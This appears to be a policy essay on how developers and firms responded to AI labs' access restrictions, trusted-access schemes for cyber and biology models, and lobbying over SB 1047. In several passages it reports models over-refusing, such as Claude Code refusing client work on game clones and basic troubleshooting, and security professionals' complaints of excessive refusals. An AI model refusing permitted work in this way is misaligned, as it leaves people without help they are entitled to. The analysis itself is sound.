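OpenAI launched its first commercial API in 2020, offering its language model GPT-3 to selected users. As a safety restriction, it required every application to pass a review before launch. According to OpenAI, reviewers asked how risky and how open-ended the application was, who would use it, and how the developer would deal with misuse. They worried most about products that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. A developer could lower the risk by filtering the output, limiting its length or having a person check it.

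OpenAI relaxed the restrictions in stages. On November 18, 2021, it removed the waiting list for GPT-3, citing progress with its safeguards, but kept the review (OpenAI, 2021). It dropped the review on March 1, 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* lists this among the changes made after six months of feedback from API customers, and says better automated monitoring made it possible.

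An OpenAI spokesperson said in TechCrunch's *OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train its models* that developers had been waiting in a queue for approval, and that the "overwhelming majority" of their apps had passed. Under the new system, OpenAI would monitor apps' traffic after launch and investigate suspicious apps. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said one of the company's main concerns was how to become "super friendly to developers". TechCrunch also pointed to growing pressure on OpenAI to turn a profit after a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft.

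If nearly every app passed, the review delayed many harmless products and stopped few dangerous ones. But a high pass rate could also mean the rules were working, because developers who expected rejection would have changed their products or never applied. These explanations are compatible, and it isn't possible to tell them apart from the approval figures.

Customers told their supplier what annoyed them, and the supplier had commercial reasons to listen. Their complaints may well have influenced the outcome without a public campaign. An observer who looked only for protests and lobbying would miss this kind of influence.

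### Three days' notice for Codex

In the same month that it dropped the review, OpenAI retired Codex, a model for writing code that it had offered free as a limited beta since 2021. It gave customers about three days' notice by email that support would end on March 23, 2023, and told them to switch to the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API* (2023), software developer Willison called the decision "a major strategic misstep" because it shook confidence in OpenAI just as competition was growing.

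In *Who is still using Codex?*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, developers described problems with switching to a replacement model. One developer's prompts ran to more than 5,000 tokens, which fit within Codex's limit of about 8,000 but exceeded the replacement's limit of about 4,000. Another had learned by trial and error which instructions suited Codex, and found that they did not work on the new model. A third began looking for alternatives and joined the waiting list for Claude. Such switching costs make hold-up possible, and they built up even though the model was free.

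One participant suspected that OpenAI was moving everyone to chat models so that it could "put more guardrails around what we can do". OpenAI's stated reason was that its newer models were better at coding. The suspicion shows how readily developers who distrust a supplier can connect an inconvenient change with safety.

Researchers had the most persuasive complaint, which was that they could not check or repeat earlier experiments without the exact model they had used. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* found 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon announced an exception for researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) quotes him as saying, "We didn't realize how much people liked this model". Researchers had to apply through a form, and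 OpenAI offered access only for a limited, unspecified time.

Developers who had built products on Codex got no such exception. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the decision by pointing out that Codex, unlike the company's regular models, had been a free beta with tight usage limits. OpenAI was evidently able to keep the main Codex model running, since its *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a fifteen-minute failure of that model in June, more than two months after the cut-off. Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, let customers keep their existing installations until June 14, 2024, according to its *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*.

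OpenAI now promises longer notice before withdrawing models, though there is no evidence that the Codex complaints caused the change. As of November 2026, it commits to at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months' for specialised versions, but preview models may get only about two weeks. It reserves the right to give less notice when safety or legal compliance requires it. Customers may therefore have the least time to switch, or to organise, when OpenAI withdraws a model for safety reasons.

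### OpenAI's block on unsupported countries

In late June 2024, OpenAI emailed developers in China to warn that it would block API traffic from countries where it did not offer its services. The block began on July 9 and also covered Iran, North Korea and Russia, according to Caixin Global (2024). OpenAI had never officially served China, but requests from there had often gone through. It did not explain why it began enforcing the rule. Lu, in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*, suggests that it may have been anticipating American national-security rules, or worrying that Chinese companies would use its models' answers to train their own.

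When OpenAI blocked access from China, developers there mostly worked around it. For *As OpenAI blocks China, developers scramble to keep GPT access through VPNs*, Jiang interviewed seven who still had access the next day through third-party services or virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. They spoke anonymously because it was unclear whether using foreign AI in China was legal. Complaining in public would have been risky for them, and OpenAI had little reason to fear that their government would react on their behalf.

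Developers in China could also keep using OpenAI's models legally. On June 25 Microsoft published instructions in Chinese for moving from OpenAI's API to the same models on Azure. According to Lu, the two companies acted differently because only Microsoft had sales targets to meet in China. Withholding a model from some customers may therefore achieve little if a reseller is free to supply them.

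Rivals also offered developers incentives to switch. TechNode (2024) reports that Zhipu AI offered former OpenAI customers 150 million free tokens and Alibaba 22 million, while Baidu offered extra tokens in proportion to a customer's previous use of OpenAI. Other companies offered free help with the move. These offers covered part of the cost of switching, so customers had less to protest about. Lu found that many developers still doubted whether Chinese models could fully replace OpenAI's, but OpenAI made no concession.

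### Access cut over ownership

In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of its supply of Claude to Windsurf, an AI code editor, with less than a week's notice, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

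Windsurf protested and turned to other suppliers. It bought what capacity it could from other companies that sold Claude, removed the affected models from its free plan, and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts. It also cut the price of using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. In a notice now published as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), the company said it had been willing to pay for Claude all along and warned that Anthropic's conduct would "harm many in the industry, not just Windsurf".

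The OpenAI deal then collapsed, and the AI company Cognition bought Windsurf in July. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that when Cognition announced the purchase, it promised Windsurf full access to the latest Claude models. Two days later, about six weeks after the cut, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's main objection had disappeared with the OpenAI deal, so the change of owner is a much better explanation for the reversal than the protest is.

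Cursor faced a similar problem in 2026. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Anysphere, Cursor's maker, on August 14. Two weeks later, OpenAI proposed ending Cursor's access to its models on November 12, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026). Cursor had about eleven weeks to prepare, whereas Windsurf had only days. Cursor also already offered other labs' models and one of its own. Both cut-offs gave downstream businesses a reason to avoid relying on a single lab, though neither was related to safety. Firms that use several labs' models have less to lose from a later safety restriction on one lab's models.

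### Other changes in 2026

A platform can also withdraw a service so gradually that few customers lose it at the same time. In May 2026 OpenAI began closing the service that let businesses fine-tune its models. It first excluded organisations that had never used the service, then in July those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can create new fine-tuned models until January 6, 2027, and can keep using them until OpenAI retires the underlying models. The customers with the most to lose therefore had eight months' notice, and the others had little reason to object. OpenAI did not mention safety in its schedule, but a lab could withdraw a risky capability in the same way.

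Anthropic's restrictions on its subscriptions annoyed some programmers for a different reason. A Claude subscription costs less than the same use through the API, but Anthropic charges subscribers by the token when they use another company's coding tool. Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, complains that this ties programmers to Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool, when some would prefer a rival's. The rule favours Anthropic over some of the businesses that build on its models.

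In the autumn, developers reported that Claude Code had started refusing to help recreate existing video games. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) reports that there was no exemption for work commissioned by clients. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* adds that basic troubleshooting also triggered refusals. The refusals appear to target copying rather than physical danger, but the complaint is the same as the one about false refusals in cybersecurity.

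### When protest worked

The main cases differ in almost everything except how little the platforms conceded:

| Change | Reason given | Notice | Developers' main response | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's cap on clients, 2012 | Consistent experience | Six months | Angry posts | Clarified which apps the cap covered |
| Twitter's ban on clients, 2023 | Existing rules | None | Closed their apps | None |
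| Facebook's data limits, 2018 | Privacy | None to three months | Little public record | Access after a new review |
| Reddit's fees, 2023 | Cost of hosting | About a month | Closures, with a blackout by moderators | Free access for some accessibility apps |
| OpenAI's review of apps, from 2020 | Misuse | In place from launch | Private feedback | Ended the review in 2023 |
| Retirement of Codex, 2023 | Better models available | Three days | Complaints, some switching | Temporary access for researchers |
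| OpenAI's country block, 2024 | Unsupported countries | Two weeks | Workarounds, some switching | None |
| Anthropic's cut to Windsurf, 2025 | Expected sale to OpenAI, scarce computing | Less than a week | Public complaint and other suppliers | Restored under a new owner |

Reddit and OpenAI gave exemptions to people who cost little to serve and did not compete with them. Outsiders also found it easy to support the claims of blind users and academic researchers. A startup that wants its coding model back has a weaker public case, even if it loses more money. Exempting the most sympathetic group may also weaken the remaining opposition, though there is no evidence in either dispute that the platform intended this.

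If these cases are a guide, an AI lab that faces complaints about a safety restriction will probably make exceptions before it abandons the rule. Hospitals and university laboratories would be likely to get them. This could be good for safety if the AI lab can verify who these users are, because the restriction would harm legitimate users less while still keeping the capability away from everyone else.

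A full reversal seems to require more leverage than most API customers have had. The booksellers who made AbeBooks back down in 2018 could sell elsewhere and acted together. Reddit's moderators also acted together, but most announced in advance that they would return within two days. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying users after a protest in 2025, but the protesters were mainly ChatGPT users rather than API customers.

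The responses to the China block and the Windsurf cut fit the prediction that firms with a good substitute will mostly switch. But each restriction came from a single lab, and none of these disputes involved a rule that removed every good substitute at once. They are therefore weak evidence of how businesses would respond to a law that covered all frontier models.

Journalists tend to write about angry developers and popular apps that close, which makes protest look more common than it is. The Codex user who joined Claude's waiting list is on record only because they mentioned it on a forum. Thousands of others may have done the same without telling anyone. The platforms know how many customers left after each change but have rarely published the figures.

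The order of events is also weak evidence of cause. OpenAI may have wanted to end its review of applications anyway, and Reddit may have planned from the start to keep moderation tools free. Only Facebook's restrictions and OpenAI's review were clearly meant as protections, and Facebook tightened its rules after a scandal while OpenAI loosened its own as it tried to attract customers.

### Developer associations that platforms pay for

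Platforms sometimes fund the associations that represent developers in politics. In 2022 Bloomberg reported that Apple provided more than half the funding for the App Association, a lobbying group that says it represents small app developers. The association opposed the Open App Markets Act, a US bill that would have forced Apple to allow rival app stores on the iPhone. Larger developers fighting Apple over its fees, including Spotify and Epic Games, supported the bill through their own coalition. Amazon and Google similarly funded the Connected Commerce Council, which spoke for small online businesses in antitrust debates.

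Some small developers may sincerely agree with the platform, perhaps because they fear that rival app stores would make customers more wary of downloading software. But when one company supplies most of an association's money, the association's positions are poor evidence of what its members would choose. The Apple case shows that developers can disagree about a rule that affects all of them, and that the platform can pay to amplify one side's views.

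No platform-funded association played a visible part in the API disputes described here. This fits the theory, since the platforms themselves had decided to change the APIs. Apple, Amazon and Google funded developer advocacy when the threat came from legislators.

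## Trusted-access schemes for dangerous capabilities

After criticism of their original decisions, Reddit exempted some accessibility apps from its fees, and OpenAI let researchers keep Codex for a while. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began building exceptions into their safety restrictions in advance. Under a trusted-access scheme, a lab blocks a capability for the general public but provides it to vetted users. The firms that lose most from the block tend to be among the first it admits, so a scheme can weaken opposition to a restriction without lifting it.

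### One request, two purposes

A security tester often has to exploit a flaw in a program, as an attacker would, to learn whether it is dangerous. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may have written the code or stolen it from a target. The lab cannot tell which from the request alone, so it looks for evidence about the user.

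OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses at three levels of access, using a publicly known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When an ordinary user asked for a working exploit, GPT-5.5 either flagged the request or offered safer help, such as a scanner that detects vulnerable versions. For a vetted user, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live internet address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group of users, built a tool for attacking live targets and tested it on a local server.

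Biology has the same problem, since knowing how a virus evades the immune system helps both vaccine designers and people who want to make the virus more dangerous. But AI labs have to vet biology applicants differently. A security tester can show that they own a system or have its owner's permission to attack it. A virus has no owner to give permission, so the lab has to judge whether the applicant's institution has a good reason to study it and supervises its staff properly.

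### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched the scheme on February 5, 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. It had trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests and added automated filters for suspicious activity. OpenAI acknowledged that these measures would affect some legitimate developers and security professionals. Under the scheme, they could avoid the filters by proving their identity. Researchers who needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only program.

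In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first participants in the company's trusted-access scheme. Most were large banks and security vendors, such as Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and CrowdStrike. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to American and British government testers to examine its abilities and safeguards. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every security test. A stronger version went to only about 30 partners in June, according to the security newsletter CyberMaterial.

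In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks and advanced research. It also released GPT-5.6-Cyber to Red users. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports completion rates for a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests, and its predecessor completed 57.3%. The general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% for the public and 2.0% for Blue users.

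Blue approval therefore made almost no difference for requests of this kind, because it removed the filters around the model but the model itself still refused. OpenAI chose difficult requests, so Blue may still be useful for everyday work such as analysing malware. But the figures show that two firms can both have "trusted access" and have very different abilities, so a count of admitted firms does not show what each can do with the model.

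By September 3, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Access to the newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, remains much more limited. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that it went first to a small number of approved customers in November.

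An applicant now describes its organisation, the defensive work it wants to do and the account it will use, and supplies whatever identity information OpenAI requests. OpenAI weighs this information along with the risks and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. After approval, an administrator must switch on the new permissions for particular employees or projects, and users must enable them for their requests. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval and accepts API requests only from internet addresses the customer has registered.

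OpenAI also monitors use, restricts it to approved purposes and requires legal attestations. In August it announced that from September 1 all individual members would need hardware security keys, small devices that make a stolen password much less useful. These measures protect against both dishonest applicants and thieves who take over trusted accounts.

The scheme has grown, but it now offers individuals less. In August OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals. By the end of November it accepted individual applications only for Blue, though a few people had Red access as an exception. Blue no longer reduces refusals on the newest general-purpose models, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. An independent researcher who passes the identity check therefore gets fewer refusals from older models such as GPT-6 Sol, but faces the same restrictions as the public on the latest ones.

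### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. On April 7, 2026, it announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. It gave access through Project Glasswing to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

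Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) promised to subsidize members' access with up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times the later price of Fable 5.1.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many of them work in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most members it could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

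Anthropic selected members by how much damage an attack on them would do, not by how much money a restriction would cost them. The two often go together, because a company whose software runs on a hundred million devices also tends to have a large security budget. But a small penetration-testing firm, which attacks clients' systems with their permission, could lose its whole business to the restriction and still not qualify.

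A week after the expansion, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that send risky questions to a weaker model, and let Glasswing members upgrade to Mythos 5. In August it began offering some of Mythos 5's benefits without direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that runs the model on a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Customers cannot give the model other tasks, which reduces the opportunities for misuse.

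On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered vetted users fewer blocks on less powerful models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, and Glasswing's members moved into the highest. The two labs' current rules are broadly similar:

| Tier | Who can apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work on models up to GPT-6 Sol |
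| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |

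All three tiers of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* include Mythos, its strongest model, so an individual can use it for defensive work. Individuals must show a government photo ID and sometimes take a live selfie. Organisations must supply a business registration number and attest to their security controls. Red Team applicants must also run background checks on staff and provide evidence of their work, such as an accreditation or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application with the US government. Anthropic keeps members' data by default so it can investigate misuse. If an organisation using the API exceeds its cap on users, all its workspaces lose access until it complies.

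Members have found flaws faster than the flaws have been fixed. They had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity by June, and Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports a total of more than 100,000 by October, apparently counting flaws of any severity. Two days after that report, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the program had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

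### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI runs a similar scheme for GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery that it released on April 16, 2026. At first only business customers in the United States could apply. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), early users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna and the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation. Applicants must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved staff in a secure environment. OpenAI opened the scheme to eligible organisations worldwide on September 11.

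A separate tier reduces the barriers to biology work on OpenAI's general-purpose models. The contract in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* puts much of the risk on the customer. An organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must also cover third-party claims if someone uses its credentials to break the terms, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. A university with a large legal department can probably accept these terms more easily than a startup with six employees.

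Approval for one field does not carry over to the other. A security firm in Anthropic's highest cyber tier, for example, faces the same biology safeguards as everyone else.

### Products that trusted access does not cover

Approval usually covers a firm's own security but not the products it sells, which seriously limits downstream businesses. OpenAI forbids members to use Daybreak for customers or resell it. A security company that wants to build on the restricted models must join a separate partner program, whose members include Accenture, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) specifies that the partner keeps control of the model and that its customers never get direct access. By September these partners offered more than 35 products and services.

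Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose own staff use Claude to do security work for clients. It also accepts defensive products in which the customer cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own instructions. A startup that sells a chatbot for penetration testers therefore cannot run it on Mythos with reduced safeguards, however thoroughly Anthropic has vetted the startup. The startup can use Mythos to secure its own servers, but its product is still subject to the public restrictions.

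So the number of admitted organisations overstates how many downstream businesses have recovered what they lost. Admission may fully satisfy a bank that wanted to test its own systems, but it may solve only the smaller part of the problem for a company that sells an AI security tool.

### How admitting 150 firms can end a campaign

Suppose a cyber restriction costs 1,000 firms a total of $50 million, and 150 of them bear 70% of the loss. The 150 lose $35 million, or about $233,000 each. The other 850 lose $15 million, or about $17,600 each. As in the earlier example, a $2 million campaign would raise the chance of ending the restriction by 10 percentage points.

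The campaign is worthwhile at first. The 1,000 firms together expect to gain $5 million from it, including $3.5 million for the 150 large firms. If the 150 split the bill, each pays about $13,300 and expects to gain about $23,300. They still have the free-rider problem, but 150 large firms can solve it more easily than 1,000 firms can.

Now suppose the lab admits the 150 firms, which removes their entire loss. The remaining firms together expect to gain only $1.5 million from a $2 million campaign, so it would lose money even if all of them paid. Admitting 15% of the firms has removed the financial case for a protest, even though the restriction still binds the other 85%.

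If the restriction cost the 1,000 firms more than about $67 million in total, the 850 firms without access would still gain more from a campaign than it cost, though they would have to organise without any large members. The effect is also weaker if the 150 admitted firms can use the restricted model to secure their own systems but not to sell products built on it, because some of their $35 million loss would remain.

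The 850 also keep some political influence that does not require $2 million. Their numbers matter to a legislator with many of them in the district, and a story about a giant lab turning away a small firm is easy to tell. Admission should therefore shift opposition from financed lobbying toward complaints in the press and letters that take little effort to sign.

### Whether admitted firms change sides

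Admitted firms could go further and defend the restriction. Suppose that half of the outsiders' $15 million loss becomes extra profit for the admitted firms, because clients move to testers with better tools. Each admitted firm then gains $50,000 from the restriction, and a campaign against it with a 10% chance of success would cost each firm $5,000 on average. That is a good reason not to help the outsiders, but hardly enough to pay for a counter-campaign, so on these numbers the admitted firms would most likely stay silent.

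Much of the available evidence fits this. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent the two months after Glasswing's launch lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A firm with a pending application also has a reason not to attack the lab in public, even though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists criticism among its grounds for rejection.

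Some admitted firms advertise their status. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* that the security company ArmorCode was accepted into Anthropic's program, and a competitor, Cycode, announced its own acceptance on its blog. If Anthropic opened the capability to everyone, both companies would lose a selling point.

A few firms have praised the restrictions themselves. In OpenAI's May announcement, Cisco's security chief, Anthony Grieco, said that "speed cannot be traded for trust" and credited the controls that companies put around a model. Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps, a security firm with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, praised the work that researchers could do in a "governed Trusted Access environment". But OpenAI chose these statements for its own announcements, where a firm that wanted the controls abolished would not have appeared. Endorsing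 a supplier's product is also very different from lobbying a government to keep a restriction.

It is also unclear how many of these firms would otherwise have opposed the restriction. Before April 2026 nobody outside Anthropic and its partners had Mythos Preview, so the members had no access to lose. Some members are cloud companies that sell Claude, and others are banks that may care more about keeping attack tools away from criminals than about using them. The evidence supports the claim that tiers redirect firms' effort toward gaining admission, but it does not yet show that admission turns opponents into supporters.

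### What happens if a lab revokes access

An admitted firm builds up switching costs like any other customer, so losing access costs it more than never having had it. Suppose the 150 firms would now lose $400,000 each, or $60 million in total. The same $2 million campaign would have an expected gain of $6 million, more than the expected gain for all 1,000 firms at the start. The scheme would also have made the firms easier to organise, since Anthropic encouraged Glasswing's members to share information with one another.

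A lab that revoked only one firm's access would face a much weaker response. The firm would expect to gain only $40,000 from a $2 million public campaign, so it would almost certainly appeal in private. If the lab had accused it of misuse, other members would be reluctant to defend it. A mass revocation would test the prediction properly.

The labs themselves have so far avoided giving members that grievance. Anthropic moved every Glasswing member to the top tier of the new program, and OpenAI is retiring the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview in February 2027 after offering newer cyber models. The closest thing to a mass revocation came from the US government, which ordered Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had its own list of approved partners. That dispute doesn't show the effect of losing privileged access alone, because the order also covered Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to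 everyone.

### The firms and researchers left outside

Many security professionals complain that frontier models refuse too much of their work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios in June that Fable 5's safeguards were deliberately conservative and would catch some legitimate work. The labs mostly respond to these complaints by expanding trusted-access schemes, and have rarely removed the blocks for everyone.

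Small firms have the most obvious grievance, since the first members were mainly large companies. Intelligibberish (2026), an unsigned blog, complains that big drug companies got GPT-Rosalind while university researchers and small biotech startups waited. It also suggests that the safety rules help OpenAI create scarcity and charge more. Axios makes a milder version of this point about cybersecurity, noting that selective access lets labs restrict dangerous abilities and still earn money from them.

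OpenAI wrote when it introduced Daybreak that advanced defensive abilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". In September it committed $1 billion over about six months to subsidised access, training and support for organisations with limited resources, such as water utilities, community banks and non-profits. Anthropic created a separate route for small penetration-testing firms that lack the usual accreditations. Applicants need, among other things, two testers with recognised certificates, proof of recent work and a business registration at least a year old, which excludes newer firms.

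The subsidy helps the outsiders who attract the most sympathy, as Reddit's exemption helped blind users. A rural water utility with free access will not complain that OpenAI ignores small organisations. The subsidy does less for a security startup that competes with OpenAI's large partners, and such a startup probably has a stronger financial reason to protest.

For foreign users, the main problems have been delay and American control. GPT-Rosalind was unavailable outside the United States for almost five months. Intelligibberish objected that scientists in developing countries, where drug-resistant diseases do the most harm, were among those who had to wait. OpenAI has since opened the scheme worldwide, and Anthropic said in June that it planned to extend Glasswing's geographical reach much further. But a European firm that tests power grids still needs a review involving the US government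 to enter Anthropic's highest tier. Some governments may find that harder to accept than a decision made by the lab alone.

Independent researchers can usually get the lower tier. Those who publish under a pseudonym must still show Anthropic a passport or similar document, which some may be unwilling to do. OpenAI said in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber addressed researchers' complaints about persistent refusals from its previous cyber model, but by late November its rules no longer let researchers working alone apply for the new one.

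Excluded firms also argue that the restrictions fail to stop attackers. MindFort, which sells automated penetration testing, says in an advertisement for its product, "Attackers are not waiting on a trusted-access program." The labs accept part of this argument. Anthropic predicted in June that many other developers would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. The labs reply that defenders should use that time to fix as much as they can.

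If that prediction is right, the outsiders' protest will also weaken over time, because a firm that expects a good substitute within a year can put up with the restriction until then and switch.

### What the labs leave out

The labs publish how many organisations they admit and how many vulnerabilities those organisations find, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's guides for applicants give no rejection rates. Without them, OpenAI's figure of 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces is hard to interpret. A 20% rejection rate would mean that OpenAI had turned away 500 applicants, while a 90% rate would mean 18,000, a much larger potential constituency. Rejection rates would still leave out firms that read the requirements and never applied.

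Waiting times are only slightly clearer. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, but warns that Red Team decisions are taking longer because of high demand, without saying how much longer. An applicant who qualifies for a lower tier gets that access in the meantime. OpenAI gives applicants no target. A three-week wait may be as bad as a rejection for a firm just hired to investigate a break-in.

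The most important information missing from both guides is a count of misuse by vetted users. The known failures involve people outside the scheme, such as the "unauthorized parties" who, according to The Verge Today, gained access to Mythos. When Glasswing launched, Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days on what it had learned, but it framed the report around vulnerabilities and security practice. A low count could reflect either careful vetting or poor detection. Still, outsiders who want the labs to admit more firms need to know how often admitted firms have abused their access, which only the labs can tell them.

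## Lobbying by startups and business users on AI safety bills

A firm can ask a lab for an exception to the lab's own restrictions, but to stop a bill it has to persuade legislators or a governor. In June 2024, more than 140 founders of AI startups signed a letter opposing California's SB 1047. The bill put its main duties on companies that spent more than $100 million training a model, so few if any of the signatories would have had to do anything. Their claims about their own legal risk were mostly wrong. Their worry about losing access to other companies' models was more reasonable, though it concerned open-weight models more than APIs.

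### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces a late version of the bill, which covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models had been trained with about a tenth as many operations.

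The developer of a covered model had to write and follow a safety plan, test the model before release, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". Such harm included mass casualties from a weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. For the most serious violations, the state could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation.

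Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have counted as a developer only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A startup that spent $200,000 adapting a model to read X-rays would have been at one-fiftieth of the cost threshold. Companies that only used a model through an API would have had no duties. The bill's supporters said on their website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that application developers would have "little or no new duties".

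### The letters against the bill

The startup investor Y Combinator published its letter on June 21. Its head of public policy, Luther Lowe, called it a "grassroots letter" that had come together in less than 48 hours (Gardiner and Korte, 2024, *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*). About half of the companies Y Combinator supported were working on AI.

The speed of the signing shows that Y Combinator could reach its founders quickly. It is weak evidence of how much they cared, because signing was free and took a few minutes. Founders who hoped an investor would help with their next funding round also had a reason to sign that was unrelated to the bill.

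The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) was also recruiting opponents. On June 19, a16z partner Midha (2024) told founders in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* to read the bill, phone their state assembly representative and post their objections on social media. The firm also published an open letter warning of a "downstream chilling effect" on small businesses (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). So investors did much of the organising, which fits the prediction that individual startups sign letters but rarely run campaigns.

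In an August 6 letter to legislators, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) argued that compliance work falls hardest on small teams and would push startups out of California. On August 22, the US Chamber of Commerce asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047. In its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the Chamber wrote that it was "especially concerned" that small businesses would stop building tools on open-source models. It added that nearly a third of California's small businesses already used AI.

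Neither association estimated what any business would lose if the bill passed. Without such figures, readers can't tell from a list of signatures whether a startup would have closed or just signed as a favour to its investor.

### Would the signatories have had duties?

The most alarming claim was Y Combinator's, that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024). The bill did at that point require developers of covered models, but not startups without such a model, to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California. But perjury requires a deliberate lie, and Wiener replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) that a mistaken prediction about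 a model would not qualify.

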